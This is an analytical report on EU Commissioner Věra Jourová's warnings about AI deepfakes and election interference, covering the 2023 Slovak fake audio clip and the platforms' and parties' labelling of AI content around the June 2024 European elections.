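# Věra Jourová's warnings about generative AI, deepfakes and the 2024 European elections

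## What did Věra Jourová warn of, and what could she do about it?

Věra Jourová, a Czech politician, was Vice-President of the European Commission for Values and Transparency from 2019 until late 2024. The Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes EU laws and supervises how governments and companies apply them. In 2023 and 2024, before the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024, Jourová warned repeatedly that artificial intelligence had made convincing fakes cheap to produce, that Russia would try to interfere in European votes, and that the last days of a campaign needed special protection. She mainly asked online platforms to detect and label AI content.

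### Her office and its limits

Jourová could propose laws together with the other commissioners, hold meetings with companies and governments, and speak in public. She could not order a platform to label or remove a post. The Commission as a body has powers over large platforms, but Thierry Breton was the commissioner in charge of digital policy.

She had even less power over elections, because national governments run them. In the first half of 2024 she visited half of the member states on a "Democracy Tour", which the European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) describes as a round of talks with election authorities and civil society. Her advice was not binding, and on 12 March she told members of the European Parliament that governments were "very much reluctant" to take concrete advice from Brussels on how to run the last days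 of a campaign (*Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2024).

### Terms and laws

Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that falsely appears to show a real person, place or event. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or to gain money or political advantage. Misinformation is false content that someone passes on in good faith. The EU also uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) for coordinated, deceptive activity by foreign states or their proxies in another country's public debate. These categories only partly overlap, since a deepfake can be a harmless joke and most kinds of disinformation need no AI.

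Three sets of rules matter here:

- The Code of Practice on Disinformation is a list of commitments that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and others signed. It dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. It was voluntary throughout 2023 and 2024, and became a code of conduct under EU law only in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*.
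- The Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks to elections, among others. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The law requires platforms to remove illegal content but does not directly prohibit disinformation, as the Wilson Center's *The European Parliament Elections Will Serve as a Litmus Test* points out.
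- The AI Act is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 50 requires companies to mark AI content and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Malta's data protection regulator, in the IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which these duties apply.

The AI Act's labelling duty came more than two years too late for the June 2024 vote. Until that duty took effect, the labelling Jourová wanted depended on the platforms' consent and on whatever pressure the Commission could apply through the Digital Services Act.

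### The statements of 2023

On 5 June 2023 Jourová and Breton met the 44 companies and organisations that had signed the Code. Twitter, now X, had left the Code the month before. According to The European Conservative (2023), Jourová told the press afterwards that the Code did not cover generative AI and that she had asked the signatories for a "dedicated separate track" to discuss it. In a message posted that day, she listed the risks of AI and the protection of elections among the signatories' "main homework".

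Birchard (2023), in *AI content*, quotes Jourová as saying that chatbots could write seemingly well-founded texts within seconds, that image generators could show events that never happened, and that software could imitate a voice from a sample of a few seconds. Chan (2023) reports in *Europe calls for tech companies to fight disinformation by labeling AI-generated content* that she asked companies that had built generative AI into their own services, such as Microsoft with its Bing search engine, to add safeguards against people who wanted to produce disinformation with it. She also asked companies whose services could spread such material to introduce technology to recognise it and label it clearly. She wanted the labels "now — immediately", but the Code gave her no way to compel companies to act.

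She returned to the subject on 26 September 2023, four days before Slovakia's parliamentary election and in the same week that a fake recording of a party leader spread there. Chan (2023) reports in *Musk's X is the largest source of disinformation, EU official says* that she called Moscow's disinformation a "multimillion-euro weapon of mass manipulation" and told the platforms to prepare for meddling. The votes at issue were the Slovak one, the Polish parliamentary election in October and the European election of 2024. DW's *EU says Elon Musk's X is biggest source of disinformation* (2023) quotes her statement that the "Kremlin and others" would "be active before elections".

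On the same day in September 2023, she addressed AI separately from Russia and in milder terms. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023), she praised the platforms for starting to tell users when content was synthetic and urged them to do more because the risks were "particularly high in the context of elections".

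### The pilot study of platforms

At the same briefing, she made her best-known remark about X, calling it "the platform with the largest ratio of mis- or disinformation posts". She took this from a pilot study by the company TrustLab, published as the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023). TrustLab's analysts searched six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain for keywords tied to popular false claims. They collected 6,155 posts and judged by hand whether each was false or misleading. Of the posts they collected, 42.8% on Twitter were false or misleading, compared with 31.3% on Facebook and 8.2% on YouTube.

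That share covers only the posts a user finds when searching for a sensitive topic, not all posts on a platform, and it is a poor guide to volume. The average false post drew about 7,430 engagements on TikTok and 362 on Twitter, although the platforms count engagement differently. News reports that called X the "biggest source" of fake news therefore went beyond what the study measured.

In Slovakia, the country about to vote, Facebook ranked above Twitter instead, at 50.2% to 43.6%, but the sample had only 179 Twitter posts and the error margins overlap. All the measured platforms except Twitter paid for the study, though TrustLab says it designed the method and analysed the results without their input. The study gives fair support to what Jourová said about X, but none to what she said that day about Russia or AI, because it excluded foreign interference and did not measure AI content separately.

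### From March 2024 to the vote

On 12 March 2024, Jourová took questions in the European Parliament on Russian interference. The Irish member Barry Andrews asked about the 24-hour media silence that some countries impose before a vote, which he thought left a vacuum for AI-made disinformation. Jourová replied that this was up to the member states, but that she was discussing with the platforms how to protect "the last 10 days before the elections against deepfakes and AI production". She feared that someone would throw a last-minute, "well-targeted weapon" onto social media and that AI might then amplify it. In this scenario, AI would both make the fake and run the automated accounts that spread it. She said the big platforms, except X, had promised to label or remove such material.

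When the Spanish member Juan Fernando López Aguilar pressed her on how the EU would respond, she called foreign interference an "almost absolute certainty", stronger in some countries than in others. She called Russia "the master" at choosing its targets and local helpers. She said the EU could put foreign producers of a campaign on its sanctions list if it had enough evidence, but national authorities would have to act under their own laws against people inside the EU who passed the material on.

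Agence Europe's *DSA, AI Act and transparency register, Věra Jourová takes stock of tools*, on the same session, adds that Jourová had asked the political groups to "resist the temptation" of deepfakes, so she evidently thought European parties might use them too. It also reports that she refused to name the parties she accused of repeating pro-Kremlin rhetoric, although a German member practically asked her to.

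She gave her most specific figure in the same period, when the Commission was issuing election guidelines to the large platforms. Digital Watch's *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections* paraphrases her as saying that a deepfake takes just 30 minutes to make and that extensive use of deepfakes could undermine the fairness of elections. The paraphrase doesn't specify what kind of deepfake she meant, and cloning a voice and faking a video of a politician giving a speech take quite different amounts of work.

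On 18 April she told the Brussels Forum, a German Marshall Fund conference, that elections should be a "competition of real people not of the robots", and admitted to being "nervous" about the coming vote, according to Brussels Signal's *Russian interference at play ahead of EP vote, warns Jourova* (2024). At a conference of fact-checkers and researchers, she said she expected the last days before the vote "to be under intensive shooting", a phrase quoted in the title of EDMO's *I expect these last days to be under intensive shooting* (2024).

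According to a Czech news agency report carried by European Newsroom, she also gave examples of stories that might appear in those days. One was that the new Parliament would ban traditional cars, and another was that its members would order a Europe-wide mobilisation and send people to fight in Ukraine. Neither story needs a deepfake, since anyone could type it in a minute, and AI would mainly help to translate, vary and spread it.

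### Five claims

Jourová never set out her case as a list of propositions. Her statements contain five, however, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Convincing fakes are now quick and cheap to make. This is a claim about the present. She spoke of seconds in June 2023 and of half an hour in March 2024, and both can be true, since a tool may answer in seconds while a usable fake of a particular politician takes longer. Speed is easy to check. Whether voters find the result convincing is harder.

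2. Fakes do most harm just before a vote. This is a forecast, and it assumes that a late fake leaves too little time for a correction to reach people. Fakes could cluster in the final days and still change few votes, so a test needs evidence of their effect as well as their dates.

3. Russia is the main threat. Here she was partly describing the past and partly forecasting the June election. She told the Parliament that an EU team, the East StratCom Task Force, had collected some 17,000 cases of pro-Kremlin information manipulation since 2015. That is a large number, but the team's job is to look for such cases, so its count cannot show that Russia does more damage than parties and activists at home.

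4. Wide use of deepfakes could make an election unfair. This one is conditional. If few deepfakes appear, the claim remains untested, and a quiet election does not refute it. She did not define "unfair" either. The nearest she came was in March 2024, when she spoke of fakes with the power to "radically mislead the citizens and change their voting preferences".

5. Labelling by platforms is a workable remedy. This is a practical judgement, and in 2023 it was also a forecast, because the technology was unfinished. Jourová said that she had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the company could detect and label AI text, and that he had answered yes, while adding that development continued. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, was less confident. He told Birchard that nothing guaranteed detection in real time and that the result would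 probably be "far from 100%". For a label to help, the platform must recognise the fake, attach the label while people are still sharing it, and have users who take notice.

### Free speech for people and not for machines

Politicians who ask platforms to act against false content can expect to be accused of censorship, and Jourová had an answer from the start. The Decoder's *EU commissioner calls for AI content labeling, but it'll be tough* quotes her June 2023 Twitter post: "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not machines." She repeated the point to the Parliament nine months later, when a member raised Russia's "army" of bots. By this reasoning, a platform can label or limit what a chatbot or automated account produces without violating anyone's freedom of speech, because only people have that right.

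However, a person usually directs the machine. Someone thinks of the picture, asks for it and decides to post it, much as a cartoonist decides to publish a drawing. The week before Jourová's June 2023 briefing, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, opened a speech to her parliament with text that ChatGPT had written, and then told her audience so. The speech was still plainly hers. Similarly, a satirist who posts an AI image of a minister is expressing their own views, as is a voter who shares it. Readers also have an interest, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects receiving information as well as imparting it.

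Her argument is strongest against networks of automated accounts that pose as citizens, because no human is behind any single message. It is a weak reason to remove a deepfake that a real person has chosen to publish. Jourová partly conceded this in the March debate, when she said that freedom of speech covers most disinformation and that only manifestly illegal content, such as terrorist material, is a simple case. Labelling avoids most of the objection because the post stays up and the reader learns how it was made. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, pressed Meta on the same grounds to label AI content and leave it online. Jourová welcomed both labelling and removal by the platforms, but removal needs a better defence than her remark about machines.

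In a later interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima, Jourová was somewhat frustrated that she had failed to make people, especially young people, feel that democracy was under threat. She thought this was getting harder because "people are increasingly manipulated online". She said she would never blame digital companies for everything, but that they amplify harmful content and the effects of disinformation, "which is wrong".

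## What happened in Slovakia in September 2023, and did the fake recording change the result?

Slovakia held an early parliamentary election on 30 September 2023. The main contenders were Smer, led by former prime minister Robert Fico, who promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and Michal Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia, a liberal, pro-Western party. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread online in which Šimečka seemed to plan election fraud with a journalist. Smer won, and newspapers asked whether a deepfake had decided a national election for the first time.

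The recording probably did not put Smer in first place. Most polls already had the party ahead, and the known audience was too small to account for its lead of almost 148,000 votes. But no one is known to have measured how the recording affected voters, and a much smaller shift could have changed which parties governed.

Jourová warned about Russian meddling two days before the recording appeared. ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by AI* reports that she also described Slovakia as "fertile terrain" for Russian propaganda. Survey evidence supports this description. The International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation, cites an analysis by the Slovak think tank Globsec in which fewer than 40% of Slovaks blamed Russia for the war in Ukraine.

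### Thursday 28 September, hour by hour

The recording lasts 2 minutes and 13 seconds and plays over a still photograph of Šimečka and another of Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N who had reported for years on corruption around Fico. The video has subtitles because the sound is poor. In the International Press Institute's translated transcript, the two voices discuss polling stations in Bratislava and votes from Roma settlements. They also discuss how to pay Tódová without anyone being able to prove it was a bribe, and the voice imitating hers asks whether she will happen to win a raffle.

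The institute reconstructed the day together with the German newspaper taz. In Bratislava time, the main events were these:

- **10:04** Someone created the video file, according to metadata that Telegram preserved.
- **10:43** The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported a statement by Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service. He accused the United States of using blackmail and bribery to secure victory for Progressive Slovakia.
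- **12:05** Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister and Supreme Court president, posted the video on his Telegram channel.
- **15:05** Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook.
- **15:20** At about this time a Facebook user sent Tódová the link. Her newspaper went to the police.
- **15:58** Denník N announced that the video was a hoax.
- **16:41** The police warned on Facebook of manipulated videos and recordings connected with the election.
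- **21:51** The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Meta in Slovakia, published its analysis.

The institute gives both 9:43 and 10:43 as the time of the RIA Novosti report. The later time is correct, because *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) puts the report at 11:43 in Moscow, which was one hour ahead of Bratislava. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), Naryshkin spoke two hours after Harabin's post, but the agency's report came about 80 minutes before the post. If the metadata is in local time, the video file already existed when the agency's report came out.

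By that morning Slovakia had entered its campaign silence, when the law bans campaigning and polling for the 48 hours before an election. According to The Dial, neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the recording. Officials could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties, and the police warning named nobody. Denník N and AFP still published corrections, and Šimečka called the clip nonsense on X. But the silence restrained the institutions best placed to reach the whole country, while an anonymous Telegram account could ignore it.

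Earlier that week, on 26 September, a video with an imitation of Šimečka's voice had falsely announced that his party would raise beer prices by 70 to 100%, according to the AI Incident Database. The far-right party Republika posted it (Savoia, *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*). The campaign silence had not yet begun, and Šimečka answered with a Facebook video of himself (Sybera 2023, *Digital propaganda revolution dominates Slovak election campaign*). Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation attacks for Progressive Slovakia, thought the beer story still drove the party's opponents to the polls.

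On the Thursday, the Slovak media regulator asked Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok to block the vote-rigging clip or label it as fake. TikTok acted first, and Meta began blocking posts late in the evening. Marček's post was still on Facebook in November, labelled as false, and Telegram left the video up. Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023) points to a gap in Meta's rules, which at the time covered faked video but not faked audio.

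### How many people heard it

Harabin's post drew just over 13,000 views and almost 500 shares. Marček shared the clip from two personal Facebook accounts, where it drew about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker who examined the recording, told Kőváry Sólymos that it had more than 100,000 views in total, and another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Both of Barca's figures are better read as views, because one person can watch a clip several times, though The Dial gives them as numbers of people and attributes the 100,000 to Facebook alone.

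The clip had roughly 143,000 recorded views across Telegram, Facebook and Instagram. Its real audience was larger, because it also spread on TikTok and YouTube, in closed groups, and by chain email with a transcript attached. Daniel Milo, who ran the Slovak interior ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, said his office had caught "just the tip of the iceberg".

We can only guess how much larger the audience was. Tomáš Kriššák of Gerulata Technologies, which tracks disinformation, spoke of hundreds of thousands of listeners in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023). Savoia writes of "millions" for the two fakes together, in a country of 5.5 million people, but no published count comes close to that. Reuters Institute's *Slovakia* calls the clip the most viral social media post of the campaign but gives no number.

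### Why nobody could trace it

Harabin forwarded the video from a private Telegram account called "Gabika Ha" rather than uploading it himself. Investigators can trace a file shared by a public Telegram group back to its source, but they cannot trace one past a hidden personal profile, so the video's earlier path is not publicly known. The clip may also have circulated in closed chats before it reached that account, and the metadata shows only when the file was created.

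Nobody has established who ran the account, but there are clues. Kőváry Sólymos found that Harabin had forwarded its posts 27 times since July 2021, and that its owner had apparently accompanied him through a festival in early September, taking photographs. When she asked whether the account belonged to his wife, whose first name is similar, he hung up. Harabin said he did not remember sharing the clip, but his spokesman later told taz that sharing it had been his "private decision". Identifying the account's owner would show who passed the video on, but not who made it.

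Both supposed speakers denied that the conversation had ever taken place. Their denials are good evidence that the recording was false, but they don't show that AI produced the voices. Someone could in principle have edited together genuine speech to make a cheapfake, which is misleading media made by simple editing or a false caption, with little or no AI. Tódová herself told The Times, "It's my words, but not my sentences."

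Barca knew of no affordable and reliable tool for detecting AI audio, so he consulted specialists and marked the passages where the intonation and melody were unnatural. Milo's office also relied on the odd tempo of the voices. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst at the Czech investigative site investigace.cz, agreed that the clip was fake but said it was impossible to tell which AI method its maker had used. The deepfake label is therefore based on experts listening to the clip. This method is enough for a newspaper correction, but it took most of a day, and a platform could not use it to label thousands of clips an hour.

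### The suspected Russian link

Suspicion fell on Russia because Naryshkin's statement and the clip were similar in content and appeared on the same morning. He alleged that Washington was working to secure the result it wanted for Progressive Slovakia, and the clip appeared to record the party's leader buying votes. The following evening, the state channel Rossiya 1 broadcast an interview in which Harabin said the election might be rigged. The Slovak foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador over Naryshkin's claims, and the embassy denied that Russia had interfered.

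Milo told Denník N that the two cases had "similar features" but that his centre could not prove a connection. He told The Dial that Russian involvement was his working hypothesis and added, "If I were a Russian operative, that's how I would have done it." This argument from motive and method would fit a Slovak culprit just as well, because anyone in Slovakia who wanted to hurt Šimečka could also have used the story of a rigged vote. Smer and Republika had both campaigned on that danger, and a survey by the Central European Digital Media Observatory found that up to 54% of voters feared fraud.

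The Rossiya 1 interview is weaker evidence than it seems. The International Press Institute's timeline describes it as an interview about the audio file, but the transcript on the same page never mentions the recording. Harabin talks instead about the statistics office and a supposed link between its IT contractor and the CIA. The institute concludes that the events "clearly show" how Russia conducts its information war, but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Naryshkin did openly try to discredit the election, but whether anyone in Russia made or ordered the clip remains unknown.

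### The criminal complaint

The International Press Institute's *Slovakia* reports that Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and damage to the rights of others. According to the institute's later timeline, the prosecutor refused on 9 January 2024 to investigate. The only reason on record is Tódová's account to taz that the prosecutor saw no recognisable criminal offence.

Women Press Freedom, by contrast, reports that the prosecutor was investigating and that Tódová testified on 6 March 2024. Both accounts would be true if the authorities had first refused the case and then reopened it, but neither source reports this or mentions a charge against anyone.

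Whether defamation should be a crime is also disputed. In its report on this election, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) advised Slovakia to stop treating defamation as a crime and leave it to the civil courts.

### Could the clip have produced Smer's lead?

Progressive Slovakia received 533,136 votes, or 17.96%, according to the Slovak State Election Commission's *Zápisnica Štátnej komisie pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán*. Smer received 681,017, or 22.94%, according to results published by the Robert Schuman Foundation, which put it 147,881 votes ahead.

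A voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two. To have put Smer ahead by switching votes, the clip must have moved at least 73,941 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, about one in 40 people who voted. If it only kept Šimečka's supporters at home, or only brought out extra Smer voters, it needed to affect 147,882 people.

The second number is higher than all the recorded views combined. The first would have required more than half of those views to come from different people who had planned to vote for Šimečka and chose Fico because of the clip. That is not credible, because some viewers watched twice or were too young to vote, and others saw the clip after the election or with a fact-checker's warning attached. Many were never going to vote for Šimečka, since Kriššák found that the clip spread particularly in Telegram channels that usually supported Fico's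 party. Even if 500,000 people heard it, about 15% of them would have had to switch their vote.

Who governed depended on the coalition as well as on who came first. Fico's party, Smer, formed a government with Hlas and the nationalist SNS, and the three parties held 79 of the 150 seats. SNS won 166,995 votes, or 5.6%, when it needed 5% to enter parliament. With about 20,000 fewer votes, it would have won no seats. Smer and Hlas would then have been a few seats short of a majority, even after SNS's ten seats were redistributed among the remaining parties. An effect of that size is possible with an audience in the hundreds of thousands. There is no evidence that the clip brought SNS any votes, but the vote counts do not rule out a decisive effect on the coalition, as they do for first place.

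### What the polls can show

The story of a stolen victory came largely from the exit polls, which had put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead. But exit polls record how people have just voted, so Saturday's polls would already have included the effect of anyone turning against Šimečka because of the clip on Thursday. The gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore a sign of bad polling. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, attribute it to distrustful Fico supporters who would not talk to pollsters. Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave The Times the same explanation.

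In *On the way to deep fake democracy*, Łabuz and Nehring (2026) examined deepfakes in 11 countries' elections and campaigns. They report that most polls before the Slovak vote predicted a Smer victory and that support for Progressive Slovakia did not drop significantly in the last days of the campaign. These findings show that Smer did not need the clip to take the lead, but they reveal little about the clip's effect because pollsters had to stop work when the pre-election silence began.

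Valášek said his party's own analysis found that it was doing better than before among undecided voters in the final days. Losing parties have a motive to blame a fake recording, so his denial carries some weight, but he gave no figures.

De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's victory to conditions much older than the recording. Websites and social media profiles had spread pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010. Almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. Before the election, only 18% trusted their government, which had collapsed after years of infighting. Over half believed false stories about election manipulation, and many voters already wanted what Fico was offering.

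This is a convincing answer to the claim that the clip alone explains the result. It is less useful for judging whether the clip moved some votes, because people who already suspect fraud may learn nothing new from such a recording or may be especially ready to act on it. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the Slovak fact-checking organisation Demagog thought the fakes might have mobilised Šimečka's opponents even if they changed nobody's mind. Afifi goes further in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, giving AI fakes a key role in energising disenchanted voters, but concedes that the analysis is speculative and short of data.

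A proper test would need a survey comparing voters who had heard the clip before the election with similar voters who had not. None of these authors had one. Łabuz and Nehring list Slovakia as one of only two cases in which they assume some influence on the result, but they judge that no deepfake in their sample was decisive. The Dial ran its article under a line saying the video "swung" the election, but acknowledges in the text that there is no definitive way to gauge the effect.

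In *Slovakia's 2023 early parliamentary elections*, the OSCE's observers judged the election competitive and pluralistic overall. Their key recommendations concern matters such as campaign finance and election disputes, and none deals with faked recordings.

### Late timing and willing politicians

De Nadal and Jančárik also warn against dismissing the clip. Studies that find little misinformation online tend to cover a limited range of countries and cannot measure what people share in encrypted messaging apps. They expect people in a country with as little trust in the news as Slovakia to consume more misinformation than those studies suggest.

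The clip's timing gives some support to Jourová's concern about the last days of a campaign. It came out when officials could not name its target, and the detailed fact-check appeared almost ten hours after Harabin's post. Hargaš complained that the damage takes hours and the reaction takes days, but the reaction was quicker in this case. Denník N's denial came within an hour of Marček's post, and AFP's analysis was online more than a day before the polls opened. Nobody knows how many of the people who heard the clip also saw a correction.

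Politicians played a large part in spreading the recording. Marček's two accounts produced up to half of the recorded Facebook views, and he told his followers he had no doubt the recording was real. Asked where he had found it, he said he received about 300 messages, apparently a day, and posted what he liked. De Nadal and Jančárik see a danger that a politician can present a fake as genuine and later claim to have believed it. This mirrors the liar's dividend, in which a dishonest person benefits because the existence of fakes lets them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Fico stayed silent about the recording. Harabin ran for president six months later and won 11.7% of the vote.

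## What did the Commission ask platforms and parties to do about AI content, and did they do it?

When the fake recording spread in Slovakia in September 2023, the Digital Services Act had applied to the largest platforms for only about a month, and the Commission had not yet told them what it expected before an election. It did so in March 2024, and in April the European political parties signed promises that Jourová had helped to negotiate.

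The platforms wrote new rules on AI content but relied largely on users to declare it. Parties in France and Italy published AI images without labels.

### From the law to the guidelines

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and Article 35 requires measures against them to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. Article 35(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on such measures.

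The European Commission held a public consultation on its guidelines for platforms from 8 February to 7 March 2024, published them on 26 March and formally adopted them on 26 April, about six weeks before the vote. The *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) advised platforms to have their measures working at least one to six months before an electoral period, and a platform that started on the day of publication had ten weeks until the vote.

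The guidelines are not binding, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* quotes the Commission's warning that platforms which depart from them "must prove" that their own measures are equally effective. If the Commission doubts this, it can demand information or open formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. The fine would be for breaching the Act rather than the guidelines, so a platform may reject a recommendation if it reduces the risk another way.

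### What the guidelines recommend

Paragraph 39 concerns very large platforms and search engines that people can use to create AI content, for example through a built-in chatbot. The Commission recommends that they:

- make AI content detectable through watermarks, metadata or similar techniques, above all when it concerns candidates, politicians or parties
- base answers about elections on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and warn users that the answers may contain errors
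- try to provoke harmful or false answers about elections before releasing a system, and keep measuring its accuracy afterwards
- block requests that break their rules on elections.

In paragraph 40, the Commission recommends that platforms on which people can spread AI content consider labelling deepfakes clearly and keeping the label on when other users share the post. Platforms should test their labels before introducing them and give users a simple tool for labelling their own material. They should also require advertisers to label AI content, and greatly reduce the reach of AI content that spreads falsehoods about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities.

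The guidelines cover audio as well as video, so the Slovak recording would have qualified both for a label and for reduced reach.

The wording is weaker for platforms that spread AI content, which should "consider" the measures, than for platforms that create it, which should "have" them in place. Both paragraphs apply only as far as the measures are "technically feasible". That is reasonable, since platforms can't label content that can't be detected, but it left a large gap in 2024. A platform could have said that it knew of no reliable detector for AI audio, as AFP's fact-checker did in Slovakia.

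### The parties' promise

On 9 April 2024, ten European political parties, which are alliances of national parties, signed a code of conduct that Jourová had developed with International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) reproduces the main clauses. The signatories promised not to produce or spread audio, images or video that deceptively faked a candidate or official, whether or not the fakes were made with AI. They also promised to clearly label any AI-generated content they used.

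This promise went further than the guidelines for platforms because it covered all AI-generated content, not just deepfakes. A party that put an obvious AI cartoon on a poster still had to label it. But the code was voluntary, and its AI clauses set no penalty.

The research groups DFRLab, Alliance4Europe and AI Forensics collected 131 unlabelled AI items that parties had shared on Instagram, X, Facebook, VKontakte and Telegram. The European Commission gives this figure in its October 2024 memo on the election. The parties were mainly France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega, both members of the far-right alliance Identity and Democracy, which had signed the code. Lega also used its images in advertisements that reached an estimated 3 million Meta users.

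DFRLab found dozens of AI images in the alliance's campaign, only one of which had a label. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister and the leader of Lega, posted an AI image of a pregnant man that drew 612,000 views on X. By contrast, Rassemblement National's most viewed post under its campaign hashtag, an AI image of a soldier in front of an EU flag, drew just over 7,000.

DFRLab's claim that nearly all these posts violated the code is too strong. The alliance had used such images since autumn 2023 but didn't sign the code until 9 April, so its earlier posts could not have violated it. The code also bound national parties only if they signed up to it, and DFRLab doesn't show that Rassemblement National or Lega had done so. Neither objection applies to the unlabelled posters that the alliance itself published after signing.

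Most of the examples illustrated slogans and were not presented as records of real events. They showed crowds of migrants, children in hijabs, and bearded men burning Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Voters could mistake some for photographs, but few showed a real politician doing something that never happened. The 131 items are good evidence that parties did not label AI content, but only weak evidence that the parties deceived anyone.

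When the Commission surveyed the parties, however, most said or implied that they had not used AI in their campaign material. Only one, from the Netherlands, confirmed that it had used AI and labelled the result.

### What the platforms did

According to the European Commission, platforms labelled AI content mainly by letting users declare that they had made it with AI. Meta and YouTube promised more prominent labels for content likely to mislead people on important subjects. TikTok banned some fakes, including those showing a public figure endorsing someone. Microsoft and OpenAI restricted what users could ask their tools to produce, and Google added watermarks to content from its Gemini app.

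Self-declaration is a poor substitute for the detection technology Jourová had asked for, because forgers won't declare their content, even if honest satirists do. One TikTok account in DFRLab's study posted two versions of an AI song praising Jordan Bardella, Rassemblement National's lead candidate. It declared only the longer version as AI-made, and more than 120 other videos then used the shorter, unlabelled one.

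Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok had also signed an industry accord on deceptive AI election content in February 2024. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, found "critical negligence" by both parties and platforms in keeping their commitments to label AI content (Euronews, 2024). ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake armageddon some media predicted* (2024) reports a finding by AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit, that companies such as OpenAI had not followed rules against creating realistic images of candidates.

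Fact-checkers and civil society groups could send urgent warnings to the platforms through a rapid response system under the Code of Practice on Disinformation. They sent 18, and the platforms acted on 12. The participants called the system a success, but 18 warnings is very few for an election in 27 countries.

The Commission sent the largest platforms more than fifty requests for information, some of them on election risks, and opened formal proceedings against Meta and X. The grounds the Commission lists for those proceedings include coordinated fake accounts and deceptive advertisements, but not AI labelling.

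### The study of 1,321 posts

*Platform Response to Disinformation during the EU Election 2024* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, is the broadest test of the platforms and covers all kinds of disinformation. Maldita.es staff checked whether platforms had taken visible action on each of 1,321 posts that European fact-checkers had identified as false, partly false or AI-generated in the four months before the vote.

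| Platform | Posts with visible action | Most common action |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 88.8% | Fact-checkers' label (77.1%) |
| Instagram | 70.7% | Fact-checkers' label (56.1%) |
| TikTok | 40.0% | Removal (32.0%) |
| X | 29.3% | Users' Community Notes (14.4%) |
| YouTube | 24.5% | General information panel or note on the source (10.2% each) |

Maldita.es' summary says that 45% of the posts drew no visible action, and the Commission repeats this figure. The study's own table gives 43%.

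Either figure could overstate or understate inaction. A platform may have shown a post to fewer people without announcing it, which the study counts as no action. But the study also counts a post as removed if the user deleted it, and it credits YouTube for panels about climate change that didn't explain what was false in the video. The gap between Facebook and YouTube is too wide for these problems to explain, and Meta paid more attention to fact-checkers' work than the other companies did.

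The study is less informative about AI because it doesn't report AI content separately. Its examples of widely seen posts that platforms left alone required no AI, so even perfect AI labelling would not have affected them. One TikTok video with over 4 million views supposedly showed farmers protesting in Poland but came from another country. An X post with 3.4 million views blamed Ukraine for an attack in Moscow.

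### Wrong answers from chatbots

Chatbots can mislead voters without anyone intending it. The Berlin-based organisation Democracy Reporting International and the German newsroom Correctiv asked Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT about the European elections. According to the European Commission, the chatbots invented information, recommended nonexistent Telegram channels and gave incorrect details about candidates. Later tests during the campaign showed better safeguards, though these varied between models and languages.

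These are the errors that paragraph 39 was meant to reduce, but the guidelines apply only to companies that run a very large platform or search engine, which at the time included Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI. The results come from the models of early 2024, which the companies have since replaced several times.

### Objections to the guidelines

*Uncertainties and Good Intentions* (2024), from CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, criticises the Commission for never defining "disinformation", "extremist speech" or "integrity of the electoral process". A company that risks a large fine over an undefined term has a reason to suppress too much. This is a fair criticism of the request to reduce the reach of misleading content, but it applies less to labelling, because the guidelines define deepfakes fairly closely.

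CELE also objects to stricter controls during campaigns, when political speech deserves the most protection. It would have preferred platforms to be more certain than usual before acting against content about candidates. The Commission did tell platforms to consider freedom of expression, including parody and satire, and to assess the effect on rights before deciding which AI content to remove, but it left that judgement to the companies.

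Requiring more certainty would also take longer, and in Slovakia there was little time left before the vote. Labels are easier to defend than removal in such cases because a mistaken label does less harm and the platform can take it off.

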